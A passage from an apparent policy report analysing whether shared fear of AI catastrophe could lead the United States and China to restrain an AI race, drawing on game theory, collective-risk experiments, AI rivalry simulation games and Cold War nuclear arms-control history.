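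*The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) describes a bargain that could work without outside enforcement. The lagging state gives up one kind of technology, and in exchange the leader shares other technical discoveries. When the rewards for being first are high, the bargain works only if the gap between the two states is neither too small nor too large. For AI, the leader might offer medical or scientific tools in return for the other state's promise not to build the most dangerous systems.

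Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) argue in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that the leader should also share methods for making AI safe, because no state gains if its rival loses control of a powerful system. The worked game mostly supports them. If shared methods reduced p from 0.20 to 0.08, a race would do both sides much less harm, but pL would fall to 1.6 and the prisoner's dilemma would return. Sharing is clearly worthwhile if the states were going to race anyway, but less clearly so if fear was about to bring them to an agreement.

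### The security dilemma and inspection

Governments may also race because each mistakes the other's caution for aggression. In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978), the political scientist Robert Jervis explained how this can happen between states that want only to be safe. What one state does to protect itself often makes another less secure, and the second state's response then seems to confirm the first's fears. Jervis argued that the problem is worst when attack is easier than defence and states cannot tell offensive weapons from defensive ones.

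AI may do badly on both counts. A model that helps engineers find and repair flaws in their own country's software can also find flaws in a rival's. Whether AI favours attack is less certain. Rendall and colleagues report fears that it could locate nuclear submarines and mobile missile launchers, which would leave a country unable to retaliate. They also cite the political scientist James Fearon, who argues that even a superintelligent system would struggle against countermeasures. Even a false belief that a first strike would work, however, could make a government quick to use its weapons in a crisis.

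Rendall and colleagues add that governments can count planes and missiles but not AI capabilities, so two states could go to war, each believing itself stronger. States that feared a decisive shift in power have sometimes attacked before it happened. Such an attack is hard to imagine between the United States and China, because both have nuclear weapons and the research still looks harmless. Leaders may also dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. This would reduce the risk of a preventive war but weaken the common fear that might produce an agreement.

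States could correct mistaken fears by letting each other inspect their arms, but they often refuse. Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman explain why in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020). An inspection has to reveal enough to show that a state is not cheating, but the same information may also help the other side to attack. If any inspection good enough to detect cheating would leave a state too exposed, the two states will not reach an agreement, even though both would gain from having fewer arms.

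The trade-off looks severe for AI. An inspector who confirmed what a data centre was training might also learn its location, how to attack its networks and which methods the developers used. If the model's weights leaked, the rival could copy years of work at once. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also see exposing sensitive information as a central obstacle, and call for methods that prove compliance while revealing as little else as possible. Engineers have proposed several such methods.

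A common danger can ease the trade-off, because a state will accept a greater loss of security in return for restraint. In the worked game, a state that puts p at 0.20 expects −3 from a race and 3 from joint restraint. If inspection were the only way to get restraint, the state would accept a loss of security of up to 6 from inspection. A state that puts p at 0.05 would accept a loss of only up to 3. Fear may also reduce the inspection needed, because in an assurance game inspectors only have to keep each side fairly confident of the other's restraint.

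But fear of a shared catastrophe does not remove the risks of inspection. A government that thought inspection would make its data centres targets might put its loss from being inspected far above 6, particularly if it also believed that a short lead in AI could decide a war.

### The argument over racing

Debates about whether a country should race for advanced AI usually concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches the most competent people in every kind of mental work. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reconstruct the case for racing before rejecting it. Its supporters think AGI could be built soon and would bring a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough to dominate all rivals. They also think national security depends on who gets that advantage, and that some rival is racing or soon will be. Some add that developers need advanced models to study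 how to make them safe, so a slower pace would delay safety research too.

According to Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, this view amounts to a prisoner's dilemma with 3 each for joint restraint, 4 and 0 if one side races alone, and 2 each if both race. They revise it in three steps:

- They cut the payoff for a joint race from 2 to 1, because racing leaves less time for safety research, laws and diplomacy.
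- They cut the payoff for racing alone from 4 to 3, because the winner might not get a decisive advantage.
- They raise the payoff for joint restraint from 3 to 5, because cooperation could reduce both AI risks and the chance of war.

The result is an assurance game. They say that only the order of the payoffs matters, not the exact numbers, but even that order depends heavily on the last step. After the first cut, racing alone still has a higher payoff than restraint, so the dilemma remains. They write that racing is no longer the dominant strategy after the second cut. Yet racing does as well as restraint against a rival that holds back and better against one that races, so a state would have to be certain that its rival would hold back before restraint was even as good. Only the assumed benefits of cooperation make restraint clearly better, and a supporter of racing would dispute those.

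The same premises support a stronger argument. An AI system that escaped control would harm a country that raced alone, just as it would harm two countries racing each other. If that loss is large enough, racing alone becomes worse than joint restraint, even if cooperation brings no extra benefit. In the worked game, this happens when p rises above 0.10.

Their doubts about a decisive advantage are more convincing. A rival can steal a model's weights, and they report that AI companies generally reach only level 2 or 3 on a five-level security scale, where level 5 would stop the best-resourced state attackers. A rival can also train its own model on the leader's outputs or sabotage the leader's data centres. Rapid progress could produce a bigger lead, but it would also make loss of control more likely, and a country that lost control of its AI could not use that lead.

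The threat of sabotage might keep states from racing. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang have proposed a system of deterrence in which any state that pushed towards superintelligence would expect rivals to disable its project. This would in effect penalise a state for racing alone. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think deterrence could gain time but are unsure whether states should try it. If data centres became hard to sabotage by hacking, states would have to rely on missiles to carry out the threat, and a government might fire them because of bad intelligence.

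If one country races, the other has more reason to expect a race and to join it. Rendall and colleagues therefore think it matters that China does not yet appear to be racing towards superintelligence, at least in public. They see little of the secrecy and technology control that marked the nuclear arms race, and note that the US government has repeatedly loosened its limits on chip exports. They quote ÓhÉigeartaigh, who concludes that the story of China racing for superintelligence and lasting dominance comes almost entirely from people associated with the United States. But this evidence would not reveal a secret programme, and the US Commerce Department tightened some of its chip rules in November 2026, after Rendall and colleagues wrote. Trump has also declared that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", and Chinese officials may take him at his word.

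Safety is a better reason to seek a lead than the hope of domination. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that a country well ahead of its rivals could slow down at the most dangerous moment and use part of its lead to work on safety. It could then negotiate an international safety regime from a position of strength. A country level with its rival would not have that freedom. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, a leader that knows it is far enough ahead takes full precautions, which supports part of this argument. Emery-Xu and colleagues note that a state that learns it is far behind may give up the race. In Perry World House and RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), the political scientist Sarah Kreps goes further and argues that faster development could make relations between the powers more stable.

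Rendall and colleagues reply that Aschenbrenner's plan depends on several doubtful assumptions. China would have to let the United States reach superintelligence without starting a war. The United States would then have to intimidate China into accepting American safety rules, or overthrow the Chinese government without unacceptable losses. American leaders would also have to use their lead for safety, and Rendall and colleagues see little sign that the Trump administration would. They add that a monopoly on superintelligence could help an American leader become a dictator.

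Both countries can make the same argument. Suppose in the worked game each state thinks the probability of catastrophe is 0.05 if it races alone, because it trusts its own engineers, and 0.20 if its rival races. Racing alone then seems worth 4, more than the 3 from joint restraint, and racing is also better if the rival races. Both will race, each believing it is the careful one, and the lead that was supposed to leave time for safety work may never appear. The case for a lead is therefore much stronger for a country that is already far ahead and can protect its models from theft than for one that would first have to win a close race.

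A supporter of racing can still argue that restraint is pointless if the rival will race anyway. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on what a country should do if it were certain of that, because they think such certainty is unrealistic and that a country's restraint makes its rival less likely to race. In the worked game, joining the race is the better choice in that situation unless a second racer would add more than five percentage points to the risk of catastrophe. A second racer might well add that much in a close race, where each side cuts its precautions to stay ahead.

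## Experiments and exercises: how people act under a common threat

Game theory predicts what people will do if they calculate well and care only about their own payoffs. Real people often do neither, so researchers have built games in which volunteers can lose real money together. Others have run exercises in which experts and officials play governments racing to develop advanced AI.

### A shared loss in the laboratory

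*The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change* (Milinski, Sommerfeld and colleagues, 2008) introduced a game that many later experiments have copied. Students played in groups of six. Each started with €40 and paid €0, €2 or €4 into a common account in each of ten rounds. The money in the account went towards a newspaper advertisement about climate change. If the account reached €120, the players kept whatever they had not paid in. If it fell short, they lost all their remaining money with a probability they knew from the start.

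A fair share was €20 each, or €2 a round. The chance of loss was 90%, 50% or 10%, with ten groups playing at each level:

| Chance of losing everything if the group fails | Average amount left if nobody pays | Amount left if all pay a fair share | Groups that reached the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | €4 | €20 | 5 of 10 |
| 50% | €20 | €20 | 1 of 10 |
| 10% | €36 | €20 | 0 of 10 |

The failures at 10% are unsurprising, because players did better on average by keeping their money and taking the risk. At 50%, paying a fair share brought no gain on average, so only caution or generosity gave players a reason to pay. The result at 90% is more worrying, because half the groups failed even though players could expect five times as much from success as from doing nothing and knew exactly how much the group needed. Each player had reason to fear that the others would pay too little and that the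 player's own money would be wasted.

Evidence about the danger can make people contribute more. *Reputation, a universal currency for human social interactions* describes an experiment in which groups of six students could pay for a similar advertisement. Students gave more if they had read a briefing from climate scientists, and substantially more when others could see their contributions. The effect of the briefing supports some of the hopes people place in an epistemic community, although the students had no strategic reason to doubt the scientists.

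Anna Dreber, who co-wrote a commentary on the 2008 experiment, told the news agency IPS that failed groups could learn to do better if they played again. Governments might likewise learn from small AI accidents, but they could not count on a second attempt after a catastrophe.

### When players don't know the threshold

In the 2008 game, everyone knew the target. In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (2012), Barrett and the economist Astrid Dannenberg tested his prediction that an unknown threshold undermines cooperation. Groups that were unsure how much they would lose cooperated about as well as when they knew, but cooperation usually collapsed when they were unsure where the threshold was.

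In *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2014) then measured how much uncertainty it takes to cause this collapse. They put 500 students into groups of ten. Each student could buy up to 20 chips, ten at €0.10 and ten at €1, and every chip bought earned each member of the group €0.05. If the group bought fewer chips than the threshold, every member lost €15. Students announced non-binding pledges before buying. In one version, the threshold was 150 chips. In the others, a computer picked it at random from a range centred on 150 after everyone had bought.

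Suppose a group is about to buy just enough chips to be completely safe, and one player considers buying one fewer expensive chip. She would save €1 and lose €0.05 in earnings, for a net gain of €0.95. If the range is 10 chips wide, the missing chip adds ten percentage points to the risk of losing €15, which costs her €1.50 on average, so she does better to buy it. If the range is 20 chips wide, the missing chip adds only five points, or €0.75, so she does better not to buy it. Buying the chip is the better choice when the range is narrower than about 15.8 chips, which is the €15 loss divided by €0.95.

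The groups behaved much as this calculation predicts:

| Threshold | Outcome for ten groups | Players who bought at least as many chips as they had pledged |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 8 avoided the loss | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | 4 removed the risk entirely, and the other 6 had at least a 30% chance of escaping | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | None avoided the loss | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | None avoided the loss | 46% |
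| 100 to 200 | 1 reduced the risk by 7%, and the rest did not reduce it | 18% |

Groups cooperated when the threshold was uncertain by about 3% either side of its expected value, but cooperation failed when the uncertainty was about 7%, a range of 140 to 160 chips. Even then, each member of a group that bought 160 chips in total would have been €16 better off than each member of a group that bought none.

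The players in these failing groups still bought more chips than the theory predicts for purely selfish people. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* also points out that people cooperate more when the threshold is uncertain than when there is none. A vague warning about AI might therefore persuade governments to do more than they otherwise would, but still too little.

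For AI, the uncertainty is far wider than 7%, and experts haven't agreed on a unit for measuring it. The best hope of avoiding Barrett and Dannenberg's result is that the potential loss is much larger. By their formula, a loss of €95 instead of €15 would have made cooperation worthwhile even with a range of 100 to 200. A government might therefore cooperate without knowing where the threshold was, but it would have to be convinced that an AI catastrophe, which has never happened, would cause far greater losses than restraint.

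### Inequality and promises

The players in these games started out equal, whereas states differ in wealth and in how advanced their AI is. *Inequality, communication, and the avoidance of disastrous climate change* (Tavoni, Dannenberg and colleagues, 2011) adapted the 2008 game to examine inequality. The experiment put 240 students into groups of six and set the chance of loss at 50%. A computer fixed everyone's payments for the first three rounds. In the equal groups, each player paid €2 a round. In the unequal groups, three players paid €4 a round and the other three paid nothing, so when players began choosing their own payments, the "poor" had €28 left and the "rich" had €40. Half the groups could also announce non-binding pledges, once just before players began choosing and once later.

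Among equal groups, 5 of 10 reached the target without pledges and 7 of 10 with them. Among unequal groups, 2 of 10 reached it without pledges and 6 of 10 with them. There were few groups, and the rise from 2 to 6 is not statistically significant by the usual standard. The players' choices help explain this rise. Rich players in successful groups paid an average of €3.17 in the first free round, compared with €2.06 in failing groups. By the end, rich and poor members of successful groups had each contributed about €20, while in failing groups the poor had contributed about €18 and the rich about €13.

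Players also judged fairness in their own favour. Afterwards, 90% of poor players but only 62% of rich players agreed that the rich should have paid more in the free rounds. The same bias could make it harder for American and Chinese negotiators to agree on a fair exchange.

Tavoni and colleagues conclude that richer countries should lead early on climate change, though they warn against reading too much into the game. The lesson is weaker still for AI, because a rich player who paid early gave up some money but did not become vulnerable to the others, whereas a country that held back first might lose its lead to a rival. Pledges also worked in this game partly because everyone knew the target. Barrett and Dannenberg's students could make pledges too, but most broke them when the threshold was very uncertain, so pledges seem to help people who already have a reason to keep them.

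The rich do not always do their part either. *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation* again used the 90% risk, gave players between €20 and €60, and found that the burden fell unfairly. *When Fairness Is Not Enough* also reports disproportionate contributions by the poor.

Politicians who answer to voters may behave differently from people playing for themselves. In *Humans choose representatives who enforce cooperation in social dilemmas through extortion* (Milinski, Hilbe and colleagues, 2016), players elected representatives to decide for them and could vote them out between games. Milinski's *Extortionate strategies dominate the climate change game*, which appears to report the same experiment, describes groups of 18 divided into six "countries" of three. Players favoured representatives who paid less than their share and relied on the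 others to make up the difference.

This kind of extortion works because one player's money can replace another's. In an AI race, a worried state cannot make up for its rival's recklessness by being more careful itself, since the rival's system could still cause the catastrophe. But a state that appeared less afraid might demand something else in return for restraint, such as access to advanced chips.

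There is less evidence on whether people from different countries can cooperate in these games. *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks* found that messages about players' feelings and expectations improved results even in culturally mixed groups. There seems to be no direct comparison of Chinese and American players facing a collective risk. Even a good one would mainly compare the habits of individual citizens, so it would provide little evidence about how a one-party state and a liberal democracy make decisions.

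### Exercises on AI rivalry

Exercises include much of the rivalry that laboratory games leave out. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes the largest published collection on AI, 43 runs of the role-playing game Intelligence Rising that its designers held between September 2020 and July 2024.

Four teams usually play the US government, the Chinese government and one large technology company from each country. Each turn covers about two years. The teams choose policies and decide what AI research to fund, and can keep either choice secret. They are racing towards "radically transformative AI", which would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did. A facilitator decides the results of their actions, often by rolling dice, and another roll helps determine whether the final AI system is safe.

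The players included students, think-tank staff and employees of AI companies, with 8 to 12 in most games. At least 39 of the 43 games included someone who worked in AI development or governance or was training to do so. Only a few games ended with an agreement to slow AI down or develop it jointly. When one did, the facilitator could explain to each party how easy it would be to cheat under the agreed checks, then secretly ask whether it would comply. Usually at least one team with substantial AI research defected.

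Some teams paused before reaching the most advanced AI, and these games often went better. But no team with the final system ready delayed its use over safety concerns, although the facilitator offered that choice in almost every game. Gruetzemacher and colleagues find this notable because many players knew about the risks and had spent the game urging others to take safety seriously.

In quite a few games, the side that was behind attacked in the final turns to stop the leader from completing its system, often because players feared that the winner would impose its values and form of government on everyone else. The facilitators came to think that a good outcome often requires an agreement that guarantees the autonomy of both democratic and non-democratic states. Each side would have to accept that the other's political system might last indefinitely, which players found hard to promise.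 Even if they did, the weaker side would need some reason to believe that the stronger side would keep its promise after winning.

Talks that began in the final turns usually failed. The best results came when teams recognised the danger early, built trust over several simulated years and agreed on strict verification. The facilitators also report that a change from a Democratic to a Republican president tended to disrupt agreements, while China behaved more consistently. This finding deserves little weight because dice decided the elections, most players came from Europe or the United States, and many were less comfortable playing Chinese leaders than Western ones.

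RAND, an American research institute, has run a different kind of exercise that includes policymakers. Rich Girven describes 52 two-hour sessions, each using one of nine crisis scenarios. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on six sessions of the Two Moonshots scenario. In the scenario, participants advise the US president after learning that China's Communist Party has approved a $200 billion programme to build AGI within 12 months. Later, a leading American company claims to have reached AGI and asks for government support.

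Participants disagreed mainly about whether falling behind China was a greater danger than threats to humanity. Those who thought it was wanted to speed up American AI or slow down China's, while those who stressed safety were willing to give up some of America's advantage to reach an understanding with China. Participants' willingness to risk a crisis with China also depended on how much of a lasting advantage they thought the first country to build AGI would have. Predd and colleagues do not report in their main findings how many participants were in each camp, so the exercise is better evidence of what divided them than of how often they favoured cooperation.

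RAND has since run an exercise on a danger that states share more completely, a global pandemic caused by the accidental release of a virus designed with AI. Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026), in another *Infinite Potential* report, describe ten sessions with 119 participants, including senior government officials. Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) describe four sessions of a scenario called Robot Insurgency, in which participants acted as the president's most senior national security advisers. Both exercises were about how the United States should prepare and respond, so they test American crisis management better than they test whether Washington and Beijing could agree on limits and keep them.

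### How far the results apply to governments

The laboratory games provide good evidence about causes. Barrett and Dannenberg kept the payoffs the same and changed only the range in which the threshold might fall, so the wider range is probably why cooperation collapsed. But the students played for small sums and had no rival security services. They could not steal each other's money, and nobody gained power over the rest by refusing to pay. The computer also reported everyone's payments accurately, so verification was free and perfect.

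Most of these differences make cooperation easier in the laboratory than between states. A group's success is therefore only weak evidence that governments would succeed, while failure under such easy conditions is a more serious warning. But governments have some advantages over students, since they can negotiate for months, employ experts and punish cheats. Barrett and Dannenberg argue that when the threshold is very uncertain, countries need some means of enforcement, such as trade restrictions.

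Exercises reintroduce spying, secrecy and the fear of domination, but they make it hard to tell what caused an outcome. The designers of Intelligence Rising also ran the games and wrote the study, largely from memory and from written records of 17 games. They built the game so that companies would race ahead unless governments acted. They also gave teams conditions for winning, so a player who refuses to delay a dangerous system may simply want to win. Players also face no real consequences for their decisions, which could make them more reckless than real leaders, or more generous, since they can't lose office for making a concession.

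There is still a good case that some of the results carry over. Barrett and Dannenberg predicted from the payoffs alone where cooperation would collapse, and it collapsed there. That threshold would be the same if the cost of restraint and the loss from catastrophe were both a million times larger. The small sums are therefore less of a problem than they seem, provided that governments also respond to costs and risks. Agreements also proved fragile in two very different settings. Students broke their pledges when they gained by it, and most AI treaties in Intelligence Rising had at least one defector.

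The effect of fear itself is harder to apply to states. In the 2008 game, raising the chance of loss from 10% to 90% increased the number of successful groups from zero to five out of ten. RAND's participants also leaned towards cooperation when they stressed threats to humanity, but RAND did not assign those beliefs at random, and people who worry about AI safety may also be more willing to trust China. A better test would put Chinese and American officials on their own countries' teams, give some groups stronger evidence of the danger, and compare how many groups reached an agreement and kept it.

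## Historical cases: nuclear weapons and the Cold War rivals

The United States and the Soviet Union had opposed political systems and hostile alliances, and from 1949 both had nuclear weapons. A nuclear war would probably have ruined the country that started it as well as its enemy. They reached several agreements on these weapons, and some lasted for decades. But their first attempt failed, and in every later case they had other reasons to agree besides fear of nuclear war.

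### The Baruch Plan, 1946

On 14 June 1946, less than a year after the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, the American financier Bernard Baruch presented a plan for international control of atomic energy to a new United Nations commission. He told the delegates that they had to choose "between the quick and the dead" (Williams 2005, Carnegie Endowment).

The Baruch Plan would have put every dangerous atomic activity under an international authority. It was based on a report prepared for the State Department by J. Robert Oppenheimer, the wartime head of the Los Alamos laboratory, and other consultants. They thought inspection alone would not be enough, so they wanted the authority to own the uranium mines and run the plants. The authority would have spread its plants among several countries so that no state gained too much if the arrangement collapsed. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory,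 the report relied more on openness and cooperation than on immediate punishment. Baruch added swift punishment for violators, possibly including atomic attack, and insisted that no country be able to veto that punishment in the Security Council.

Within days the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed instead to ban atomic weapons and destroy them all within three months. Each government would punish violators under its own laws.

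The two plans differed over which country should take the first risk. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) point out in *International Control of Powerful Technology* that Baruch's plan began with a survey of Soviet resources and ended with the surrender of American bombs. Washington could have learned what uranium the Soviet Union had and then abandoned the process. Under Gromyko's plan, the United States would have given up its monopoly first, with little assurance that the Soviet Union was not secretly building a bomb. In December 1946, ten members of the commission voted for the American plan, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which amounted to a veto.

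Zaidi and Dafoe think the Baruch Plan faced so many obstacles that better diplomacy would not have saved it. Any inspection thorough enough to reassure Washington would also have shown it where to bomb Soviet plants, an early case of the trade-off between transparency and security that makes arms control rare. The Soviets had reason to worry about an attack. Several American generals favoured a preventive strike while the United States still had a nuclear monopoly, and even the pacifist philosopher Bertrand Russell wanted it to threaten war.

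The Baruch Plan's failure is weaker evidence than it looks against the claim that common fear is enough for a binding agreement, because the people making the decisions were less afraid than Baruch's speech suggested. Most American policymakers looked no more than a decade ahead and expected to keep their nuclear monopoly for many years. Zaidi and Dafoe report a Washington joke that the Russians could not deliver a bomb in a suitcase because they did not know how to make a suitcase. The first Soviet test, in August 1949, surprised most American planners. Stalin seems to have feared neither the bomb's effects nor an arms race, and he had already committed himself to building a bomb.

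The danger was widely acknowledged, but the two governments had little shared appreciation of the risk. Zaidi and Dafoe's list of changes that might have rescued international control includes a more equal balance of power and a Soviet Union content with junior status, as well as leaders who were far more worried about an arms race, so they don't treat fear alone as sufficient. They caution that this is a single case and that historians know much less about the Soviet side.

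They also think AI would be harder to control than nuclear weapons because private companies develop it, it is cheaper to build, and no event like Hiroshima has made its dangers vivid. On the other hand, today's great powers know more about each other than Truman and Stalin did, and their interests are less completely opposed.

### From the Cuban missile crisis to the hotline

In October 1962, the United States discovered Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba, and the two countries came close to war over the next thirteen days. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, withdrew the missiles after President Kennedy promised not to invade Cuba and secretly agreed to remove American missiles from Turkey. Diplomatic messages took hours to arrive during the crisis, and Khrushchev announced his decision over Moscow radio partly to save time.

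On 20 June 1963, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up the hotline, a direct link between their capitals. Kennedy described it that day as a first step towards reducing the risk of war by accident or miscalculation. The Arms Control Association's *Hotline Agreements* links the timing to the recent Cuban missile crisis.

The idea of a hotline was older than the Cuban Missile Crisis. Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung's *Hot Line Agreement Entered Into Force* traces it to talks that began in 1954, when the Soviet Union proposed safeguards against surprise attack. In early 1962, months before the crisis, both sides submitted draft disarmament treaties that included measures against accidental war. The crisis apparently persuaded the leaders to take up one of these measures without waiting for agreement on disarmament.

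The hotline was easier to agree on because neither side had to give up weapons or admit inspectors. As FAS explains, each government only had to keep the equipment on its own territory working and deliver messages promptly to its leader.

The United States used the hotline during the Arab-Israeli war of 1967 to prevent the Soviets from misreading American fleet movements in the Mediterranean, according to the commentary published with the *Memorandum of Understanding* (1963) that established the link. The two sides used it again in the war of 1973, and agreed to modernise it in 1971, 1984 and 1988.

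The hotline between Washington and Moscow is good evidence that fear can help rivals agree on something, but weaker evidence that fear can restrain them. President Carter used it to protest against the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979, but the troops stayed. A government can also decline to answer. In February 2023, China's defence minister refused a call from his American counterpart after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon. An AI incident channel would likewise depend on each government's willingness to use it during a dispute.

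### The Partial Test Ban Treaty

Six weeks after the hotline agreement, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed the Partial (or Limited) Test Ban Treaty. It prohibited nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. According to the summary in *Limited Test Ban Treaty (1963)*, states could still test underground if no radioactive debris left their territory.

Fear of nuclear war after Cuba was only one reason for the treaty. People had been protesting against fallout, the radioactive dust from tests, since the 1950s. In 1954 an American test of 15 megatons, equal to 15 million tons of TNT, contaminated the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. ADST (2016), an archive of diplomats' recollections, describes how concern grew with such tests and with a 50-megaton Soviet explosion in October 1961. Here too the states that caused the harm also suffered it, because fallout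 landed on their own citizens. The protests help explain why governments wanted to end atmospheric tests, but not why they did so in 1963, since both superpowers had resumed atmospheric testing in 1961 and 1962 despite the protests.

The limits of seismic detection largely explain why the ban was only partial. Aircraft and ground stations could pick up debris from an atmospheric test without entering the country that conducted it, but underground explosions could be hard to tell from earthquakes. The US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency's *Comprehensive Test Ban*, a formerly secret official history, records that the United States wanted a limited number of on-site inspections each year, while the Soviet Union claimed that each side's own instruments were sufficient. By early 1963, Washington was asking for seven inspections a year and Moscow was offering two or three.

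The United States also wanted to keep other countries from getting the bomb. Documents in the National Security Archive's *The Test Ban Challenge* show that American officials had linked a test ban to this aim since the 1950s. Kennedy was especially worried about China, and in July 1963 he told his negotiator, Averell Harriman, to find out whether Khrushchev would help stop its nuclear programme. Khrushchev would not, but he had quarrelled with Mao Zedong and was willing to sign a treaty that China opposed. France and China both refused to join, and China tested its first bomb in October 1964. Still, the historian Richard Rhodes, quoted by the Nuclear Museum, thinks the treaty slowed the spread of nuclear weapons by making tests much more expensive.

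The best evidence that the Cuban crisis helped produce the 1963 test ban is the timing. Negotiators had failed to agree on a comprehensive ban for nearly five years, then agreed on a partial one within weeks of opening talks in Moscow on 15 July 1963. They had considered partial bans before, but now the two leaders remembered how close they had recently come to war, and both wanted an agreement.

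But the same leaders, with the same memory, could not agree on a comprehensive ban, which required inspectors. They agreed only on the version that each side could verify from outside. This suggests that fear made them more willing to sign an agreement, but that the need for verification limited which agreements were possible. The comparison is imperfect, because military officials in both countries also wanted to keep testing underground.

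Burr and Montford, in *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963*, regard the end of the superpowers' atmospheric tests as a major success for public health. Compliance was imperfect. Underground tests sometimes released radioactive gas that crossed borders, and documents published by the National Security Archive (2013) describe a "gentlemen's agreement" that spared both governments public criticism over possible breaches. Governments that want an agreement to survive may tolerate small violations, which makes the agreement more durable but published compliance records less reliable.

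The 1963 Limited Test Ban Treaty did little to slow the arms race. The National Security Archive argues that it even eased the development of new weapons by making underground tests routine. A comprehensive treaty followed only in 1996, and neither the United States nor China has ratified it.

### How experts carried ideas between the two systems

Soviet scientists could not campaign against their government as American scientists could, but some of them had access to its leaders. From 1957 they met Western colleagues at the Pugwash conferences, which grew out of a manifesto by Russell and Albert Einstein on the danger of nuclear war. Participants attended as individuals, although Soviet scientists needed official permission. The requirement made them less independent, but it also meant that their government was likely to hear what they had learned.

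In September 1962, American and Soviet scientists at a Pugwash meeting in London suggested monitoring underground nuclear tests with sealed, automatic seismic stations, which they called "black boxes". By December, Khrushchev was offering to accept three such stations on Soviet territory. The offer shows how quickly an idea could get from a private meeting to a head of government, although it did not lead to a comprehensive test ban because Washington still wanted more on-site inspections.

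The best-known case of expert influence is the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972. It allowed each superpower only two sites for defence against long-range missiles, and a 1974 protocol reduced this to one. Experts supported limiting even a purely defensive weapon because a country that could shoot down most incoming missiles might be tempted to strike first and rely on its defences to stop the few missiles its rival had left. The rival would build more missiles to get through, and both countries would spend more and be in greater danger in a crisis.

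Emanuel Adler (1992), in *The Emergence of Cooperation*, argues that American strategists, scientists and economists developed the reasoning behind arms control, which did not follow automatically from the existence of nuclear weapons. They worked it out mainly in the late 1950s and early 1960s, at research institutes such as RAND and in seminars at Harvard and MIT. Some brought arms control into official policy by joining or advising the Kennedy administration. The group then spread its ideas to Soviet scientists and officials through Pugwash, smaller private meetings and eventually arms control negotiations. In Adler's account, this epistemic community was at first a national one, and its ideas became international because a powerful government adopted them.

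Soviet leaders were slow to accept the argument. When Defense Secretary Robert McNamara explained it to the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, at a summit in 1967, Kosygin answered that defence was moral and attack was not. Five years later his government signed the treaty. Adler's account fits this change, but so do other explanations. Missile defences were expensive and easy to fool with decoys. In 1969 the US Senate had narrowly voted to proceed with an American system, which gave Moscow a reason to negotiate limits on a competition it might lose. By then the Soviet Union also had roughly as many long-range missiles as the United States, so accepting a limit no longer meant accepting inferiority. Satellites could also observe large radars and launch sites, so inspectors were not needed for this.

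Experts probably helped most by showing the two governments what to trade. Without the idea that defences could be dangerous, the governments might have spent years bargaining over missile numbers alone. But the idea became policy only once both governments had an interest in it and a way to check compliance. Similarly, if Chinese and American researchers agreed on which AI capabilities were most dangerous, their governments would still have to want a limit and be able to verify it.

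### Whether nuclear winter moved Soviet leaders

In 1983, a team of American scientists that included Carl Sagan published calculations suggesting that smoke from burning cities could block sunlight and cool much of the Earth below freezing for months. Crops would fail in countries far from the war. If this was right, a first strike could ruin the attacker even if the enemy never fired back. In game theory, fear should restrain a state most when its own action would endanger it whatever its rival does.

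Soviet scientists soon published similar results, and some of them had access to the leadership. Yevgeny Velikhov, a physicist who promoted the research, later advised Mikhail Gorbachev on arms control. In a 2000 interview, Gorbachev said that knowledge of nuclear winter had been "a great stimulus" to act.

There are reasons to doubt that the research changed Soviet policy much. Gorbachev was speaking more than a decade later, when having listened to scientists reflected well on him. The Soviet government had also found nuclear winter useful in its campaign against American missiles. Soviet work relied partly on an American climate model, so it was not fully independent confirmation. By 1986, some American researchers were predicting a much milder cooling. Soviet leaders had also already been saying publicly for years that nobody could win a nuclear war.

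Records from the time suggest that money and technology influenced Gorbachev more than the research on nuclear winter did. Shortly before his October 1986 summit with Reagan in Reykjavik, he warned the Politburo, the Communist Party's top decision-making body, that the country would lose a new round of the arms race because it was already at the limit of its abilities. The first major treaty he signed also left most warheads in place, more than enough to cause a nuclear winter if the original calculations were right. The research may well have strengthened his dislike of nuclear weapons, but there is little evidence that he would have acted differently without it.

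### Sharing safety technology with a rival

A common danger can also give a state reason to make its enemy's weapons safer. A rogue Soviet officer who launched a missile without orders could have killed Americans. In *Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding examines when states act on this interest. One of his main examples is the permissive action link, a coded lock that prevents unauthorised use of a nuclear weapon.

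The United States developed these locks around 1960 and let the Soviet Union know about them. In December 1962, two months after the Cuban crisis, Pentagon official John McNaughton discussed them in a public speech. American experts also raised the subject privately with Soviet colleagues. The United States withheld design details, but the Soviets learned that such locks were feasible and why they were useful.

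By contrast, the Clinton administration refused when Chinese weapons scientists asked for help with similar technology in the 1990s. During the same decade, American and Russian weapons laboratories cooperated closely on protecting warheads and nuclear material. After 2001, Washington gave Pakistan equipment and training for nuclear security but held back its most sensitive warhead technology. Pakistan feared that American devices might contain hidden switches for disabling its weapons.

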